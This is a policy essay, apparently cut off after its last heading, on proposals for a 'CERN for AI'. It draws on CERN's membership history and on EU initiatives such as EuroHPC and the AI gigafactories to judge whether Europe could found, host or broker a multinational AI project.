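# Europe as Host or Neutral Broker for an International AI Project

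## The proposal and the claims it rests on

Some researchers, think tanks and officials want European governments to found a joint artificial intelligence project, house it in Europe and let other states join. Their usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which began with twelve European states in 1954 and has since admitted more. Some advocates want the project to build AI systems that can compete with the best American ones, while others want it to test such systems and work out how to make them safe. In a third, diplomatic version, a European body would bring the United States and China into an arrangement that neither would join at the other's invitation.

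The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The Centre proposes that the states of the European Union (EU) and the European Economic Area found the institution with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, and estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. Countries that joined later would become either full or partial members. Full members would pay substantially more, vote, and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would take part only in lower-security work, such as basic research that reveals nothing dangerous. Both kinds of member would have to meet criteria fixed in advance, which might include democracy, human rights and the rule of law.

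### Frontier models and who makes them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train one by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, on thousands of specialised chips, until the network gives good answers. The finished numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's consent, so the partners in a joint project have to settle early who may hold a copy. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model.

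The case for sharing costs rests on the difference between running a model and training it. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, and each country can pay for its own. Training is a one-time, upfront cost that doesn't depend on the number of users, and it is growing fast. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) used figures from Epoch AI and others to project that the cost of a leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the computing cluster behind it from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. They doubt that any single middle-sized country could keep up with those costs, but think a group of them could.

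Two countries are already paying such sums. By the same authors' figures for 2025, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China about 15% and the EU about 5%. Most of the leading developers are also American or Chinese. Other states with enough money, talent or technology to matter in AI are often called middle powers, though Abecassis and colleagues prefer "bridge powers". They propose a partnership of these states, with European compute as one contribution among several, rather than a European project that other states join as guests.

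### Which Europe

"Europe" can refer to several different actors in these proposals. The EU is a union of 27 states with its own law, courts and budget. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU law and runs EU programmes. A coalition of European states is a looser group of governments that agree to do something together, inside or outside the EU's legal framework, and it may include non-EU countries such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. One such coalition founded CERN decades before the EU existed. A newer one, of seven EU states, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory, on 2 December 2026 with the Commission's support, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*.

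Who can join depends partly on which of these actors founds the project. In Swissinfo's early 2025 report *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*, a Commission spokeswoman said that the Commission's initiative was "normally" for EU countries, and that the reference to CERN was symbolic and implied no role for Switzerland. Switzerland therefore had no assured place in the project, even though CERN has its seat there. A coalition acting under its own treaty could invite Switzerland without asking Brussels, but it would have to raise money that the EU budget might otherwise have supplied.

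### What "CERN for AI" refers to

The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank that works on international governance, has reportedly catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". The exact numbers may be wrong, because they come second-hand from a reply to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the commenter says they wrote the reply with the AI model Claude. The reply also lists four meanings of the label, which are easier to trust because actual proposals match each of them: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models.

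The public counterweight is the oldest of these in Europe. Researchers in the network CLAIRE have used the label "CERN for AI" since 2018, and CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure, alongside research and early-stage development. Science|Business reported that the European Commission's scientific advisers had proposed a more modest European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, which would give academics shared computing power and data for using AI in their research. Critics of that plan thought it was too narrow, too scattered across Europe and lacked a concrete budget.

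The London policy institute Chatham House examined the safety institute version of the proposal. Such a body could leave model-building to others and focus on safety research, producing benchmarks and auditing tools that companies have little reason to supply. At the other extreme, the Future of Life Institute (2024) used "CERN for AI" for an international megaproject that would move the training of frontier models into one facility and share the results under the oversight of a monitoring agency. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage likewise wanted to merge the existing frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project. Neither of these two proposals depends on a European founder.

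For a state deciding whether to join, the important difference is whether the joint project is a frontier project, which aims to train frontier models, or a safety project, which tests models and researches how to make them safe without having to train the most capable ones itself. A frontier project needs chips, electricity and money on the scale of the projections above. A safety project needs less of all three, but it needs access to models that belong to others, and Chatham House warned that it would depend on companies to share information they would rather keep private. The Centre for Future Generations wants to combine the two in an institution that researches reliability from the first day and could later work on the most advanced systems in the world.

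Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, gave the label official standing. In July 2024 she proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN". In *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, Reddel and Pataki (2024) took this as an endorsement of the larger idea. Seven months later she told a summit in Paris, "We want to replicate the success story of the CERN laboratory in Geneva." *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (European Commission, 2025) ties that ambition to AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training very large models. The Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), published the same day, describes a €20 billion fund and four sites with about 100,000 chips each, and quotes her calling the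 partnership "akin to a CERN for AI".

Two passages of the speech bear on whether she was proposing something other states could join. She said "Talents of the world are welcome," which invites individuals but not governments. A foreign researcher could work in a gigafactory without their home country gaining a vote. She also told the summit that Europe should focus on adopting AI in particular industries rather than chase others' strengths. A data centre for very large models can serve that aim, but building one falls short of a promise to match the American laboratories.

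Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of the board of CAIRNE (the current name of CLAIRE), accuse the Commission of playing with words. They list six features that in their view made CERN succeed:

- An international treaty established it.
- It is independent of industry, of any single government and of bodies like the Commission, and it takes only public money.
- Each member country sends both a scientific and a political delegate to its governing body.
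- The treaty secures its funding for decades.
- It gathers people and machines in one place.
- Scientists come for a time and then carry what they have learned back home.

They find none of this in the gigafactories or in the Commission's programme for AI in science, which they describe as largely a bundle of research grants. They want a coalition of EU members and "like-minded countries" to commit to providing what is missing.

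Later events have mostly strengthened their complaint. According to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, which relays reporting by Politico, the plan had become seven sites of varying size by the time the Commission opened bidding for the gigafactories in July 2026. Industrial consortia would build them, each backed by at least one national government, and public money would cover no more than 35% of the investment. The winners were due by early 2027. Nvidia, Google DeepMind and others have meanwhile made pledges to the science programme, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. CERN itself is taking part through a partnership with the French company Mistral to build a large AI model for physics.

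The Commission's case has some merit. Chatham House describes CERN's main job as providing machines too expensive for any one country, and shared compute is fairly similar. But a gigafactory will have owners and customers, not member states of its own, so another government would have nothing to join.

The Centre for Future Generations' plan also departs from the six features, although it keeps membership. The Centre prefers a Joint Undertaking to a new international treaty. A Joint Undertaking is an EU body set up under Article 187 of the EU's founding treaty to run a research programme with states and companies. Private partners would contribute money but have only an advisory role. Political representatives would fill the board, and scientists would advise them. Anyone who cites CERN's record in support of such a plan has to show that the record does not depend on the features the plan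 leaves out.

### Founding group, host and broker

Discussions of European leadership in AI tend to conflate three roles that different parties can fill. The founding group consists of the states that set up a joint project, write its rules and decide who may join later. The host is the state or union where the project's site or computers are located and whose law applies to them. A broker brings rivals into an agreement or a joint body without being one of the rivals.

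Switzerland hosts CERN, but a council of the member states governs it. According to Swissinfo, the founders chose Switzerland for its neutrality and easy access. Each member state, including Switzerland, sends two delegates to the council and has one vote, and the council normally decides by simple majority. A state can also found a project without hosting any of it, as Canada presumably would under the Centre's plan. EFAI has seven founders, and its launch document does not specify where the promised computing time will come from.

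A broker does not have to be the host. In 1981 Algeria brokered the accords that ended the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran. The accords created a tribunal to hear claims between the two countries, which the Netherlands hosts in The Hague.

Some of the AI literature uses "broker" more loosely. Abecassis and colleagues write that bridge powers could be "trusted brokers", meaning that hospitals, banks and other cautious customers would buy reliable AI from countries with strong data protection and courts. Chatham House imagines a body that would broker researchers' access to company models. Neither use implies that Europe could bring Washington and Beijing into joint negotiations. That role would also be hard to reconcile with the entry criteria in the Centre's blueprint, because a club that tests applicants for democracy and tries to keep technology from geopolitical competitors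 is unlikely to admit China.

### The argument in six premises

Once the roles are separated, the case for Europe rests on six claims, whose importance depends on the goal. Hoos and Irgens want technological sovereignty, and a laboratory that stayed mostly European would still achieve much of that. Uniting the middle powers requires the project to grow. Mediating between the United States and China requires that growth and also requires both countries to see Europe as independent.

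1. A small founding group can grow into a wide membership. This fails if the founders' rules or interests keep newcomers out, or leave them so little say that they see no point in joining.
2. European bodies can admit outsiders, which in EU law means third countries, the states that are not EU members. This fails if the available legal forms reserve membership, or the sensitive part of the work, for EU states and governments will not write a new one.
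3. Outsiders would trust Europe as host. This fails if a European host could cut a partner off from the computers or the model weights and no agreement could credibly prevent it.
4. Europe is independent enough of Washington to be a broker. This fails if the United States could stop a European initiative by withholding chips, cloud services or military protection, or if Beijing believes that it could.
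5. Europe has enough to offer. This fails if states with money and talent to spare would get better models sooner by buying from American or Chinese companies, or, for a safety project, if those companies will not open their models to it.
6. No better founder exists. This fails if some other state or group could start sooner, with more compute or with more trust from the states that matter; *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for one, contains a proposal for a partnership of allied governments and companies under American leadership.

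## How CERN grew beyond its founders

The idea that a small founding group can grow into a wide membership rests largely on CERN, which had 12 member states in 1954 and has 25 today. Most of the growth came late. CERN had only 12 members again after Spain left in 1969, and the number didn't rise until Spain returned in 1983. The first full member from outside Europe joined 60 years after CERN's founding. Scientists from other continents came much earlier, usually without their governments joining. CERN's history is therefore better evidence that scientists from other countries will use a shared laboratory than that their governments will join it.

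### An American push for a European laboratory

European scientists were calling for a joint laboratory before the United States took up the idea. According to CERN's historical timeline, the French physicist Louis de Broglie made the first official proposal at a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. Six months later, at a meeting in Florence of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, the American physicist and Nobel laureate Isidor Rabi introduced a resolution authorising UNESCO to help countries form regional research laboratories. The New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950) reported that Rabi wanted to start with a nuclear physics laboratory in Western Europe, equipped with a cyclotron, an early kind of particle accelerator.

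Rabi's support mattered because physics was then closely tied to bombs, reactors and state secrets. In Physics Today (2004), the historian John Krige argues that Europeans took the resolution as a sign that Washington would not obstruct them. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, ended American hopes of keeping a near monopoly on nuclear technology and made the United States readier to share information with allies.

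Krige also finds American interests behind the move, which the State Department had authorised. The United States had developed radar, jet aircraft and the atomic bomb from discoveries made abroad, and it wanted European science to recover. A State Department report that Rabi had helped prepare described international exchange as valuable partly because it was a discreet way to gauge what foreign scientists could do. West Germany, which Rabi named as a possible member before it had joined UNESCO, could rebuild its physics inside a structure that confined it to non-military research. The United States gave no money, though Rabi asked the Marshall Plan office in Paris for funds.

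Rabi also insisted that the new laboratory have no nuclear reactor. Brookhaven, the American laboratory he took as his model, had both a reactor and an accelerator, and many Europeans expected the new laboratory to have both. Rabi thought a reactor would wreck the project, because reactors led to atomic power and each government would put its own interests and its private dealings with Washington ahead of the common laboratory. An accelerator did not directly strengthen any country's industry or army, so governments could share one.

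How much credit Rabi deserves is disputed. In *Cern's Early History Revisited*, a reply to Krige, Schopper (2005), a former director general of CERN, argued that the resolution essentially summed up earlier European proposals for a joint centre, made by physicists such as Edoardo Amaldi and Pierre Auger and by a group of French, British and German politicians. Rabi himself said that after Florence he "bowed out, since this was to be a European affair." *Blazing the Trail to CERN, 1949-54*, Westfall's review of the first volume of the *History of CERN*, also credits several independent initiatives. These accounts are compatible if Europeans supplied the plan and the Americans removed an obstacle to it. On that reading, the consent of the leading scientific power is part of the precedent, and anyone who invokes CERN for AI has to ask whether it would be given again.

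Eleven governments signed a provisional agreement in February 1952, and twelve states signed the final convention in 1953. CERN's *Our Member States* lists the twelve as Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia.

The founders also wrote their choice of Geneva into the treaty. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) could take effect only after ratification by at least seven states, including Switzerland, that were together responsible for 75% of the contributions. It entered into force on 29 September 1954.

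### The terms of membership

The convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Members pay according to their average net national income over three years, although the council may cap any member's share or reduce a poorer state's. Each member has one vote regardless of what it pays, and the budget needs a two-thirds majority. CERN's *Our Governance* adds that in practice the council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

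The founders also protected themselves against partners who came late or left early. Any state joining after 1954 has to make a special contribution towards past capital spending, and that money reduces what the older members owe. No member could give notice to withdraw during the first seven years.

### Accession and the decision of 2010

A state that wants to join applies to the president of the council, who must give the members at least three months' notice before they discuss the request. Every member must then agree to admit the state. The convention does not require applicants to be democracies or to respect human rights, and when the members revised the membership rules in 2010, they left such judgements to each government.

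CERN's convention describes collaboration "among European States" but nowhere restricts membership to them. According to CERN Courier (2014), this ambiguity was deliberate. The provisional council of the early 1950s could not agree on whether to admit members from outside Europe, so it chose wording that left the question open. Later councils repeatedly interpreted the convention as limiting membership to European states. In June 2010 the council reversed this position and opened membership to states outside Europe. It could do so by resolution because the convention had never excluded them. An amendment would have needed written acceptance from every member state.

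Money was part of the motive. CERN Bulletin's *Broader horizons ahead* (2010) presented the change as a way to find new resources. Countries outside Europe had supplied about 10% of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest accelerator, and CERN Courier doubted that such an arrangement would work for a bigger successor.

CERN's *Hundred and Fifty-Fifth Session of Council* (2010) records the new rules, which opened full membership to states anywhere in the world and created a new associate status. Together with the older arrangements, they gave states four ways to take part:

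- **Full members** pay full dues, vote in the council and share in all important decisions.
- **Associate members** typically pay a tenth of what they would owe as full members. They may attend council meetings but not vote. The council admits them by consensus, and a state seeking full membership must first spend at least two years as an associate.
- **Observers** attend council meetings and receive its documents, as JINR's *Observer Status* (2014) explains, but take no part in decisions. The 2010 resolution was meant to phase this status out for states, yet Japan and the United States still had it in 2025.
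- **Partners under a cooperation agreement** work with CERN on terms that normally run for five years. According to CERN (2023), the agreements renew themselves unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire.

The table sets out the main changes, with accession dates from CERN.

| Date | Step | Terms and money |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Convention enters into force with 12 founders | Dues follow national income; one vote each |
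| 1961 | Yugoslavia, a founder, leaves; Spain joins | Spain leaves in 1969 and returns in 1983 |
| 1991–1999 | Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia (from 1993 the Czech and Slovak republics) and Bulgaria join | Full membership; the convention requires a special contribution to past capital spending |
| By 2010 | Japan, the United States and other non-European states help to build the LHC | About 10% of the accelerator, mostly equipment rather than cash |
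| 2010 | Council opens membership to all states | Unanimous resolution; no change to the convention |
| 2014 | Israel becomes the first non-European full member | Associate from October 2011; unanimous vote |
| 2010–2025 | Brazil, India and Pakistan become associates | Typically a tenth of full dues; no vote |
| 2024 | CERN ends cooperation with Belarus and Russia | CERN and its partners take over Russian commitments, including 50 million Swiss francs in equipment |
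| 2025 | Slovenia becomes the 25th member | Had opened accession talks after the 2010 decision |

The accessions of the 1990s followed the end of the Cold War, an event outside CERN's control. CERN's own decision in 2010 has had a modest effect on full membership, and Israel remains the only full member from outside Europe. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel voted full member of CERN, first non-European country to be admitted* reported a unanimous vote, but Israel had by then been an associate for more than two years.

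Even nearby countries have been slow to join. CERN Courier reported that Cyprus was among the states that could open talks on full membership after the 2010 decision. In July 2026 the Cypriot parliament approved agreements that make the country an associate member, but not a full member for now (Νεοφύτου, 2026, *Η Βουλή κύρωσε συμφωνίες για νέο καθεστώς της Κύπρου*, Cyprus News Agency). Ireland, an EU member, applied for associate status in November 2023 and obtained it sixteen months later (AlphaGalileo, 2025, *Ireland to become an Associate Member State of CERN*).

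### Why scientists came and most governments did not

Scientists came to CERN for its accelerators. The founders planned a proton synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator, with an energy above ten gigaelectronvolts, while the accelerator Brookhaven was assembling in 1950 was designed for three. CERN's synchrotron started up in 1959 and put the laboratory at the front of its field. Later machines became so expensive that few governments would pay for a rival. The United States cancelled its Superconducting Super Collider in 1993. When CERN's Large Hadron Collider began its physics programme in 2010, physicists who wanted to work at the highest energies had to go to Geneva.

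CERN had just over 6,000 users in 2004 and almost 11,000 a decade later, according to CERN Courier, and non-member states accounted for more of the increase than members did. North Americans were the largest group from non-member states, while numbers from Asia and Latin America grew fastest. *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (Tsesmelis, 2017) put the total at about 13,000 users, compared with about 2,500 staff.

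Particle physics has no direct military or commercial value, so a visiting team could learn everything CERN knew without weakening its hosts. But this openness also gave governments a reason not to join, since their scientists could take part without the state paying full dues. American physicists use CERN intensively, for example, though the United States has never become a member. Full membership adds a vote and better access to contracts. CERN awards about 500 million Swiss francs in contracts each year to firms in its member and associate states, but many governments have evidently decided that the benefits of full membership aren't worth the dues.

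CERN's position isn't permanent. China has considered building a larger collider, and CERN regards that as a threat to its leadership.

### The break with Russia

CERN's formal cooperation with Russian institutes began in 1967, in the middle of the Cold War, and ended because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion began. In December 2023 it decided not to renew the cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus. Those with Belarus expired in June 2024 and those with Russia in November 2024.

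Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the invasion, and that about 90 could stay because colleagues helped them find posts elsewhere. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, as well as the promised equipment. These sums are small beside CERN's annual budget of more than a billion francs.

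CERN made one exception, for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, near Moscow, which has a separate agreement. Existing joint work may continue, but CERN will not start new projects with the institute. Critics want to end this tie too, because Russia supplies nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees. Defenders of the tie want to keep a channel through which cooperation could resume after the war. Some physicists oppose the whole break, arguing that CERN's purpose was to keep scientists talking across borders.

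The separation was easier because Russia had only a loose legal tie to CERN. It had applied for membership or associate status in the years after 2010 but had not become a full member. Expelling a full member requires two-thirds of the members to find that it has failed to fulfil its obligations, while the council only had to give Russia notice. This arrangement suits founders who want to admit rivals cautiously, but an outside government could fairly conclude that its place depends on decisions in which it has no vote.

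### A frontier project under CERN's rules

Hoos and Irgens describe the original CERN as a way for Europe to get a grasp on atomic technology and so secure its sovereignty. "Europe would never be independent otherwise," they write. Krige's account of Rabi's reactor suggests instead that governments could agree on CERN because it left out the part of atomic technology with the greatest industrial and military value.

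A frontier model is more like a nuclear reactor than a particle accelerator, because both armies and companies can use it. Governments would also have their own supplies of American chips and models to protect, much as governments in 1950 had their own atomic dealings with Washington. The founders of an AI project could copy CERN's ban on military work into their treaty, but it would be hard to enforce, because any member that held the model weights could use them for military purposes at home.

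CERN's publication rule would be even harder to copy. Applied literally, it would give the finished model to everyone, including states that had paid nothing and states that the founders feared. The Centre for Future Generations would avoid this by reserving the most sensitive models for full members, but the project would then have to vet staff and decide which governments may see what. CERN's record offers little guidance on either. A break with a partner would also do more damage than CERN's break with Russia did. The physicists who left took knowledge that CERN publishes anyway, but a departing government might keep a copy of the weights, and the others could not get it back.

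Commercial value would cause trouble even among close allies. CERN's members compete for supply contracts but not for the discoveries, which nobody can sell. A frontier model is a product, so its owners would have to decide who may sell it, whether members' companies get access first, and whether it should compete with firms that individual members support, such as Mistral in France.

The larger sums would also make the rule of one vote per state harder to keep. The Centre for Future Generations' estimate for each of the first three years is six or seven times CERN's 2026 budget, and the total is at least half of what CERN's members have invested in the laboratory over seventy years. A government that paid a fifth of the bill might not accept the same vote as one that paid a hundredth.

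An international AI project's hardware would age too fast for it to add members at CERN's pace. The LHC should run until 2041, so a state can take ten years to decide on membership and still join in time to use it. AI developers replace their chips every few years, and Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of a leading training run would rise about thirteenfold between 2025 and 2028. Ireland took sixteen months to go from application to associate status at CERN, which would be a long time for an AI project.

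The entry fee makes the problem worse. CERN's newcomers pay towards existing equipment, and in 2010 the council's delegates thought this charge needed more work. In AI, a latecomer would pay for nearly obsolete chips, and could reasonably prefer to wait and help buy the next set. If every outsider waited, the founders would pay for the riskiest years alone.

Finally, the leaders in AI are private companies. In 1950 the leading accelerators belonged to universities and public laboratories, whose physicists stood to gain from a strong European partner. American AI companies would gain much less from a publicly funded competitor. Several have already built frontier models, so the project could not offer a machine that exists nowhere else, as CERN does with the LHC. Europe would also start out behind in compute.

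CERN's growth is weak evidence that a multinational frontier AI project is feasible, because such a project would lack almost every condition that made it easy for CERN to admit outsiders. The lack of those conditions does not make the project impossible.

### A safety project under the same rules

A safety project fits the precedent better. Testing methods and research into why models misbehave become more useful as more people adopt them, so the partners could publish much of the work, as CERN does. The results would not compete with anyone's product, and it would matter less that the chips were a generation old. The American motives that Krige describes could also have a parallel here, since a laboratory where scientists from rival countries meet would let each government learn something about what the others can do.

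Secrecy would remain a problem for part of an AI project's work. It would be dangerous, for example, to publish a detailed account of how a model helps someone attack a power grid. CERN's convention lets members withhold information when they think sharing it would harm their security. That exemption does little damage in particle physics, but in AI testing it would cover many of the findings that other members most need.

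The greater difficulty is that a safety project would have no equivalent of CERN's accelerator, which was the reason physicists accepted CERN's rules. The nearest thing would be access to the newest models, which companies control. The dependence on companies that Chatham House warned of would therefore limit the project's growth as well as its research. A company could deal with a single government's testing institute instead, or with nobody, and a state has little reason to join a testing body that has no more access than the state could get alone.

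A group of governments might overcome this by bargaining together. Companies would find it harder to refuse a bloc whose customers they need than to refuse a small country. Access won this way would give outsiders a reason to join, as the accelerator did, and each new member with a sizeable market would increase the group's bargaining power. CERN never had to bargain for its machine, so its history doesn't show whether this would work.

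### Can the model be adapted?

Those who want to adapt CERN's model argue that its value lies in the institution rather than the physics. Hoos and Irgens call CERN's convention "a tried-and-tested model for organising large research agendas". Schopper says JINR and SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan built around a source of intense X-rays and other light, were modelled on CERN. But both are physics laboratories, so they don't show that the model works for a technology with large commercial and military value. JINR's dependence on Russia also shows that the same institutional form can leave one state dominant.

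CERN's founders succeeded by separating out a part of nuclear research that they could share. In the late 1940s high-energy physics was not yet a separate field, and a sceptic could have said that the atom was too strategic for any shared laboratory. Advocates of an AI project could do the same and begin with safety research. The separation would be harder than it was in physics, because an accelerator is no use as a power station, while researchers who study the risks of a frontier model need access to the model itself.

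The convention also divides CERN's work into programmes, an approach that the Centre for Future Generations doesn't use in its two classes of member. Every CERN member must join at least one programme from a basic set, pays only for the programmes it joins and normally votes only on those. An AI body could make safety research its basic programme and model training an optional one, with stricter security and separate dues. States that stayed out of the optional programme would still be full members with a vote on everything else. The body would need a narrower publication rule than CERN's, and its founders should agree on it at the start if later changes would require every member's consent.

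CERN's experience suggests that this flexibility has limits. CERN Courier called it "inconceivable" that CERN could build its next large machine within the membership, governance and funding structures that had worked for the LHC. The first stage of the leading candidate for that machine would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, spread over many years. A frontier AI project on the scale that the Centre for Future Generations proposes would need about twice as much in three years.

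CERN's slow accession record also suggests bringing in the important partners before the treaty exists. Its twelve founders set the terms together, and most later members waited decades to join. The Centre's plan to include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada from the start is therefore sensible, and the same reasoning would apply to Japan, South Korea or India if the founders want them. Including more partners would make the negotiation longer. CERN's founders had a modest budget and no commercial stakes to argue over, and they still needed more than two and a half years to get from the provisional agreement to a convention in force.

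## Which European AI initiatives can admit other states

No European AI initiative now gives non-EU governments quite the same standing as EU governments. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys and runs Europe's shared supercomputers, comes closest, with 12 non-EU countries among its 39 participating states. EFAI, the laboratory that seven EU states launched in December 2026, could admit non-EU states under EU law but has none among its founders. The gigafactories will serve non-EU states as users, and RAISE, the Commission's programme for AI in science, has no member states of any kind. EU law allows European bodies to admit outsiders, but EU governments and the Commission write the terms, and outsiders have no vote when the law changes.

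The table gives the terms for states outside the EU as of December 2026. "Association" means an agreement under which a non-EU state pays into an EU programme and takes part in it.

| Initiative | Which outside states can take part | Who decides | What they get | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | States with association; 12 so far | The EU, which must first agree to association | The right to apply for computing time; a seat on the board | Votes on the EU regulation that governs it |
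| Gigafactories | EuroHPC's participating states | The EU, as for EuroHPC | Use of the machines; possibly a share in buying computing time | Hosting a site |
| EFAI | States with association, if the consortium's rules allow them | The founders, subject to objection by the Commission | Possibly membership and a vote | A majority of the votes, whatever they pay |
| RAISE | None as members | The Commission | Research grants, for states with association | Any formal say as a member |

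### Association to Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe, the EU's research and innovation fund, is the most important programme here. Researchers in an associated country apply for funding on the same terms as researchers in the EU. According to Research Professional News' *Canada's prime minister describes EU programme as "world's greatest" research and innovation*, Horizon Europe is the first EU research programme to offer association beyond Europe's neighbourhood. New Zealand was the first distant country to reach a deal, and Japan and South Korea were in talks by November 2023.

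Canada signed an agreement to join Horizon Europe in July 2024, after formal talks that ran from late 2022 to late 2023. Eunews counted it as the twentieth non-EU country in the programme. The agreement puts Canadian researchers on equal terms with European ones, but only in Pillar II, which funds large joint projects (European Commission, 2024). Canada contributes €99.3 million over four years.

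Association to Horizon Europe also expires when the programme ends in 2027. ERA Portal Austria (2026), in its report on a meeting between EU and Canadian officials, gives 2028 as the expected start of the successor programme, and a country that wants to stay in will need to agree terms for it. An AI project that relied on association for its foreign members would have to renegotiate their place every seven years or so, which is awkward for partners that have to budget for chips and staff.

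RAISE has no institution for other states to join, so a government associated with Horizon Europe can at most help its own researchers apply for grants. *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) calls RAISE a "virtual institute" that gathers resources for developing AI and applying it in science. The European Commission gave the pilot €107 million from Horizon Europe. Companies, including American ones such as Nvidia, can become named contributors by pledging models, computing capacity, software licences, data or money. According to The Brussels Times, they must show lasting support for science beyond their direct commercial interests.

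### EuroHPC and the entry of Canada

EuroHPC has gone much further in admitting governments. Before Canada joined, it had 38 participating states, according to UA.News' *Canada to join EU supercomputer network*, which relays a Politico report. They included the 27 EU members, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Israel and Turkey. EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026) dates Canada's entry to 30 October 2026, at a summit in Montréal. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, had earlier reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wanted Canada to be the first "offshore" country to join.

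Canada gains access to more powerful supercomputers than its own. Its best machine ranks 95th in the world, while JUPITER, the EuroHPC machine at Jülich in Germany, ranks fifth, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. Canadian laboratories and companies can also use the EuroHPC network's ten quantum computers and its 19 AI factories, which help researchers and start-ups train models on the supercomputers. BetaKit describes access to JUPITER as a right to apply, so Canadian teams will compete for time with teams from the other participating states.

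Canada also gets a seat on EuroHPC's governing board. The board consists of the Commission and the 39 participating states, according to OKDiario's *Es oficial* (2026), which cites the Commission's digital department. The Centre for Future Generations lists EuroHPC among the EU bodies that weight some votes by investment. Canada will probably have little influence on those votes, because it has so far contributed through the Horizon Europe payment it was already making.

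Under EuroHPC's founding regulation, researchers and companies from a non-EU participating state are also eligible for a project only if their country is associated with a programme related to that project. Canada's association covers one part of Horizon Europe, so work that EuroHPC funds from another EU programme could stay closed to Canadians until Canada's government negotiates again.

The EuroHPC regulation is EU law. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the 27 member governments vote, adopts it on a proposal from the Commission. When the EU rewrote the regulation to make room for the gigafactories, the Council changed the Commission's text on how to buy computing time. Britain, Norway and Switzerland take part in EuroHPC, but their ministers had no vote on the change. They could only lobby the ministers who did, or raise the matter on EuroHPC's board, which has to apply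 the regulation as it stands.

Even so, Canada's entry is better evidence of openness than anything in CERN's membership record. EuroHPC has taken in 12 non-EU states since its creation in 2018, while CERN has gained one full member from outside Europe since changing its policy in 2010. Governments evidently find a limited status easier to grant and accept when it comes with access to a machine their scientists want.

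Countries can also take part in the network in a more limited way by hosting an "antenna", a centre that gives their AI researchers and companies secure remote access to the supercomputers. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU member states to host AI Factory Antenna* (2025) reports that Iceland, Moldova, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom will host antennas. A small country may find this access more valuable than a vote, and the EU can include more countries at little expense without sharing control.

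Canada may eventually add its own supercomputer to the European network. It is building a public AI supercomputer under an 890-million-dollar programme, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that he was open to connecting it. Part of the network would then be in Canada, under Canadian law, and Canada would have bargaining power that it now lacks as a user.

### The gigafactories

The gigafactories are the most expensive part of Europe's AI plans, and outside governments have the smallest role in them relative to the money involved. The Commission's call for bids, opened in July 2026, offers up to €10 billion in EU and national money. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that four smaller projects could each receive up to €500 million from the EU in two phases, and three larger ones up to €1 billion each. Participating member states must match the EU's money.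 A project can occupy one site, several sites in one member state, or cooperating sites in different countries.

EuroHPC will buy computing time from the consortia that own the centres, jointly with governments that have signed a procurement agreement. The Council's text allows non-EU participating states to join a purchase "where applicable", so the United Kingdom or Norway could in principle become a buyer. None has done so yet. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* lists 18 signatories, all of them EU members.

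Clubic reports that the finished centres will be open to users in every participating state, including Canada. A Canadian company could therefore train a model in a European gigafactory, but its government would have no say over who else does so or what the owners charge private customers.

Foreign companies have a clearer role than foreign governments, at least as suppliers. After a trade agreement between the EU and the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure the consortia can get chips. If a foreign investor bought part of a consortium, its home government would still gain no vote. The gigafactories could supply an international project with compute, but a separate body would have to represent the governments.

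### EFAI and the meaning of "other states"

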